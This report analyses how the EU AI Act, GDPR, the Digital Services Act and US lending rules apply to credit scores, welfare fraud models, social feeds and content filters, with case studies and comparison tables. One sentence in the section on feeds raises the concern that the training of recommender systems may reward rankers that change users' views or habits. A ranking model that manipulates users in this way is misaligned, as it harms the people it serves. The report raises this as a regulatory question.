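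An invented example shows how this can happen without the model using race. A simple model gives ten similar borrowers the same 6% risk of default. A flexible model finds a pattern that separates them, and gives eight a 4.5% risk and the other two 12%. The average is still 6%, but two people now face a much higher interest rate or a refusal. If people from one ethnic group more often fit the riskier pattern, that group loses from the switch to the flexible model.

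When the researchers simulated a lending market, the random forest widened the differences in interest rates both between ethnic groups and within them, mostly because it was more flexible, rather than because it indirectly inferred borrowers' race. But it also gave loans to slightly more people, so it wasn't worse for everyone. The simulation was based on people who had obtained mortgages between 2009 and 2013, and no lender changed its model.

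This is the best evidence here that technique matters by itself, because the researchers changed the model and kept the borrowers the same. It gives lawmakers a reason to examine a switch from a scorecard to boosted trees, but not to exempt the scorecard, which could already be unfair.

### Would the AI Act have caught these faults?

The Act's definition is a poor guide to harm in these cases. It excludes Robodebt, probably the most damaging of the simple systems, but clearly includes Amsterdam's model, which the city tested carefully and abandoned.

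| System | AI under the EU definition? | Main fault | Would the high-risk duties have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No, because people wrote the rule | An unlawful calculation that recipients had to disprove | No, because they wouldn't apply |
| French benefit score | Unclear, because it is a logistic regression | Checks concentrated on poorer and lone-parent families, though CNAF says this is justified | Partly |
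| Dutch childcare model | Probably, because it learned from past cases | Use of nationality, and reviewers who got no reasons | Yes for these faults, but not for the repayment rule |
| US health software | Probably, because its developer fitted it to patient records | Predicted cost instead of illness | Only if testers questioned the target |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Yes | Wrongly flagged some groups more than others | The city found the fault without them |

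The answers in the last column assume that the duties had been in force and had covered each system's use. The Act didn't exist when most of these systems were running, and it wouldn't cover Australian or American agencies in their own countries.

A basic test would have exposed Robodebt's error. Officials could have calculated benefits for a few hundred people with irregular earnings from their fortnightly payslips, then compared the results with those based on averaged income. But the government already had tribunal decisions that pointed to the problem, so the test results might have changed nothing. A rule against collecting a debt until an official had confirmed the person's actual earnings would probably have helped more.

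The US health software could have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. A careful examiner might have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, but one who assumed it was would have found little wrong.

In the Dutch case, a bias check should have drawn attention to the nationality input. The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, which the Dutch reviewers could not do. Neither duty would have stopped officials from reclaiming a year's benefit over a missing signature.

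CNAF has already done much of what the Act would require of its score. It used representative data, documented the model, analysed its effects on different groups and concluded that the differences were justified. The Act would give regulators a right to inspect this work, but discrimination law mainly determines whether the differences are lawful, so the claimants are relying on it.

It is also unclear whether the score would be high-risk. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reclaim them, and CNAF could argue that its score only suggests whom to check. If the score counts as high-risk AI, the duties will apply to the current version from August 2030 at the latest, because CNAF is a public body and introduced it before the cut-off. CNAF kept the previous version for about six years, so it may have replaced this one by then.

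## Which other laws already cover credit scores, feeds and filters?

A good deal of law applies to credit scores and the feeds of the largest social networks whether or not they count as AI, but very little applies to email spam filters. The laws covering scores and feeds are the best answer to the worry that routine systems escape regulation by falling outside AI law. A lender that convinces a regulator that logistic regression isn't AI still has to obey privacy, consumer credit and discrimination law.

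But most of these laws help people after a decision has gone against them and do less to make companies test their software first. The United States has also weakened several of its protections since 2025.

### Credit scores in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The article doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to boosted trees, scorecards and hand-written rules. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

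In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument by SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The case concerned a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

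The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman might never have got an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have been the decision-maker and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

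A weakness of the ruling is that the same score could be an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not when it goes to a bank whose staff weigh it against payslips and savings. Banks therefore have a reason to add a human reviewer, as employers do under California's rules. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret the right in Article 22, which had applied since 2018.

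In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of such an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. But the information the credit firm later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

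The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she must be able to understand the explanation. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The firm must meet this standard even if its model is complicated. If the firm claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

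SCHUFA could use its published points to give such an explanation, for example by telling someone who resolved a payment problem two years ago that a clean record would have added 112 points. A lender that uses boosted trees could rerun the model, changing one fact at a time. This is easy to compute, but in such a model the effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's income or debts.

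The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further than Article 22 by giving borrowers rights whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. A lender therefore can't avoid these rules by adding a token reviewer. The borrower can ask a human for a clear explanation, put their own case and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses someone after an automated check must tell them the check was automated and explain how to contest the decision.

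Under the directive, these rules apply from 20 November 2026. They cover most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages. Because a directive works through national laws, borrowers may have to wait if their country is late in passing one.

### Explaining a refusal in the US

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must provide an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision.

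The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to "complex algorithms" in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The bureau said lenders can't use a model too opaque for them to state the real reasons. A second circular warned lenders against picking the nearest reason on a sample form when it wasn't the true one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

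The underlying duty still applies. The bureau left Regulation B's section on notices unchanged when it rewrote other parts in 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. NCLC (2025) had already advised consumers' lawyers on how to keep using the 67 documents that the bureau withdrew. A court could well interpret the duty for opaque models as the 2022 circular did, but lenders no longer have an official statement of that interpretation.

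### The end of the "effects test"

The larger change concerns discrimination. Since 1977, Regulation B had included an "effects test" for what lawyers call disparate impact. Under this test, a lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

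Suppose two credit models predict default equally well.

| Invented model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| B | 58% | 50% | 0.86 |

Under the effects test, a lender that knew about model B and still used model A would have struggled to defend that choice, because B meets the same need with a smaller gap. Under the CFPB's new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no such test. An applicant relying on the rule would now need evidence of intent, for example that the lender chose postcodes as a stand-in for race to keep Black borrowers out.

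This matters a great deal for learned models, because their developers rarely intend gaps like those in Fuster and colleagues' mortgage simulation. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes the abandoned test as a tool for weeding out "unintended bias".

The CFPB mainly argues that the Act's text never supported the disparate impact test. NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, as employment law does, and that the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact in employment law in 1971. A judge who agrees with NCLC can disregard the bureau's reading, since American courts no longer have to defer to how an agency interprets a law.

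Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked courts to strike down parts of the rule. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, so its account of the rule comes from one side of the case.

Other laws still allow claims about unintended discrimination. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows them. Some states have their own rules, but these are also being challenged. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' argument that New Jersey's rule pushes them towards choices based on race. For now, a borrower's protection depends on the kind of loan and the state, and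 someone refused a car loan in a state without such a law has lost the most.

### Bank guidance that covers the old models and leaves out the new ones

American bank supervisors also publish guidance on the models themselves. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. It resembles the AI Act's high-risk duties more closely than any of the laws above do. It describes how banks should test a model, have sufficiently independent experts challenge it, validate it (normally before first use) and then compare its predictions with actual outcomes. It also recommends keeping documentation and a list of the bank's models, and checking models bought from other companies.

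Its scope is nearly the opposite of the *International AI Safety Report*'s. It covers "traditional statistical and quantitative models" and older kinds of AI, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software not based on statistical or economic theory, so a lending version of the benefits formula probably wouldn't be covered. A logistic-regression scorecard almost certainly would be, though the new definition includes the word "complex" and a bank could try to argue that a scorecard isn't. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies narrowed the definition to reduce the number of systems covered.

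The guidance replaced a framework from 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Supervisors had therefore treated credit scores as models for almost thirty years without needing to call them AI.

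Banks risk less by ignoring the new guidance than by ignoring a law. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they mostly don't supervise non-bank lenders.

The guidance also defines model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences", such as losses and errors in a bank's accounts. A model that wrongly turns away reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood might cost a large bank very little, so its validators could approve it without checking whether it wrongly rejects them.

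### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers feed rankers directly. It defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that suggests information to users or determines the order in which it appears. Even a feed sorted by date can meet that definition, although the Commission's guidelines on AI would treat such a feed as ordinary data processing.

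All but the smallest platforms must state in their terms the main criteria their recommenders use and any options users have to change them. Very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. They must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). They must do this assessment every year and before launching any new feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. An independent auditor then checks whether they have complied.

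The systemic risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. This approach suits feeds better than the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, because it covers the combined effect of thousands of small ranking choices, whatever the platform intended. The duty can also extend to more services as they change. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* reports that WhatsApp came under it in January 2026 because its Channels feature had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU.

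The option without profiling probably does less. Platforms can make the profiled feed the default, and most people leave defaults alone. Switching may also come too late. In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching off the ranked feed didn't undo its political effect. Platforms can also make the option tiresome to use. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling when the user moved around or reopened the app.

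A more basic weakness of risk assessments is that companies write their own. The Board's first yearly overview drew on platforms' own assessments, audits and transparency reports as well as independent sources, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The overview lists serious risks but then finds the platforms' measures effective, which is why Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* calls its conclusions "accommodating". *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a critique published in July 2026, argues that the overview is largely a "descriptive compilation" that doesn't deliver the risk-based approach the law calls for.

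An assessment could test whether the way a company trains and selects rankers rewards those that change users, a question alignment researchers have raised. The DSA doesn't specifically require that test, and a platform that earns more when people scroll longer has little reason to run it voluntarily.

The Commission has been slow to enforce the DSA against ranking systems. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these concerned how X orders posts, though the lack of data makes the ordering harder for outsiders to study. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the platform's new Grok-based ranker. The following month it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, and named the personalised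 recommender as one of the causes.

The United States has no comparable federal law, though New York and California have passed laws restricting personalised feeds for children.

### What the "first point of entry" changes

The AI Act's 2026 amendment links the Act to the DSA. Recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into a very large platform. The Commission already enforces the DSA against these companies, so it starts from documents they already have to produce. It can ask its AI Office for an opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

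This changes little for an ordinary feed ranker, because the ranker isn't high-risk and the AI Act contains almost nothing to enforce against it. It matters more for high-risk software on the same platform, such as a system that decides who sees a job advert. An assessment of risks to society may not cover that system's training data. Yet an older part of the Act, *Recital 118*, presumes that AI built into these platforms meets the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

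Recital 32 also lets the Commission use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a platform's DSA file showed that its job-advert software favoured men, the platform could refuse to let the AI Office use that file against it. The restriction is meant to stop authorities from punishing a company twice for the same conduct, but it makes the two laws harder to treat as a single system of supervision.

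### Content filters and their error rates

When a social network in the EU removes or demotes a post, the Digital Services Act generally requires it to tell the user why and whether it used automated tools. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. A user who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. These rights apply whether the filter is a neural network or a list of banned words.

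The duty to explain has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or spam. Spammers don't deserve an explanation for every message, but a small business whose post a filter mistakes for spam may not get one either, because the platform believes the exception applies.

Platforms must also publish yearly reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Very large platforms have to break these down by EU language, which is useful because a filter trained mostly on English may do badly in Maltese. But an error rate can mean several things. Suppose a filter checks a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. It removes 9,000 of those and 3,000 acceptable posts. Then 500 of the affected users appeal, and the platform restores 300 posts, all of them acceptable.

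| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all posts | (1,000 + 3,000) / 1,000,000 | 0.4% |
| Removals later reversed | 300 / 12,000 | 2.5% |
| Wrong removals among all removals | 3,000 / 12,000 | 25% |
| Successful appeals among all appeals | 300 / 500 | 60% |

All four describe the same filter. A company would prefer to report the first, and a critic would prefer the last. The third is the most useful to someone whose post was removed, but a platform can calculate it only by having people recheck a random sample of removals, because counting reversals misses everyone who didn't appeal.

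Meta has given a rough figure of this third kind. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that it was removing millions of posts a day, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two in ten of these removals might have been mistakes. That would mean hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions a day. Meta had a reason to stress its errors, because Kaplan was defending its decision to moderate less, but companies seldom exaggerate their own mistakes by much.

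### Almost nothing covers email spam filters

The DSA's complaint and dispute rights don't cover ordinary email, because email isn't an online platform as the law defines it. The DSA's general duty to report on moderation may apply to email providers, but they could argue that moving a message to a junk folder isn't moderation. GDPR applies to the personal data in the messages, but its Article 22 would rarely help, since losing one email seldom affects anyone as much as being refused a loan. Most spam laws, such as the US CAN-SPAM Act, regulate senders rather than filters.

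In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields a provider from liability when it acts in good faith to filter out material it considers objectionable. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its fundraising emails to spam for political reasons. A federal judge dismissed the claims in 2023, partly because of Section 230. In August 2025 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission warned Google that partisan filtering might still break consumer protection law.

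The lack of rules is easier to defend for spam filters than for credit scores. Recipients can open the spam folder, move a message back or change providers, which gives them a quick form of appeal. Senders can't do this, and may never learn that a filter hid their message. A duty to publish the share of wanted mail that a filter blocks would cost a large provider little. Google's last such figure dates from 2015.

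### How these duties compare with the AI Act's

The table compares the main duties for high-risk AI with what other laws require. "Partly" means a rule exists but is narrower or less specific.

| High-risk duty | Credit score, EU | Credit score, US | Very large feed, EU | Social media filter, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Partly, through a privacy impact assessment | Only in guidance for banks | Partly, through risk assessments | Partly, on very large platforms |
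| Good training data | Partly, because personal data must be accurate | Partly, because credit reports must be accurate | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Documentation | Partly | Only in guidance for banks | Yes, for risks and audits | Yearly reports |
| Human oversight | On request | No | No | When a user complains |
| Explanation | Yes | Main reasons for a refusal | General criteria only | Yes, except for spam |
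| Redress | Yes | Correcting errors, or suing | Choosing a feed without profiling | Complaint, then a dispute body |

Other laws match or exceed the AI Act on the rights at the bottom of the table. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions and lets them complain to a regulator, but it doesn't entitle a rejected borrower to a new decision. The Consumer Credit Directive at least entitles the borrower to a review. The rights under these other laws also cover older credit scores that grandfathering may permanently exempt from the Act's high-risk duties.

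The largest gaps are in testing and training data, and individual rights can't easily fill them. A woman refused a loan may get an accurate explanation, such as that her short credit history lowered her score by 40 points. But she can't learn from it whether the model refuses reliable women more often than reliable men, because that pattern shows up only when someone compares thousands of applicants. Amsterdam discovered that its welfare model was unfair by making this kind of comparison in a trial. The high-risk duties would require a lender to look for such patterns before scoring any applicants. European privacy law also encourages lenders to look for them but is much less specific about what to test, and in the US the effects test had given lenders a strong reason to look.
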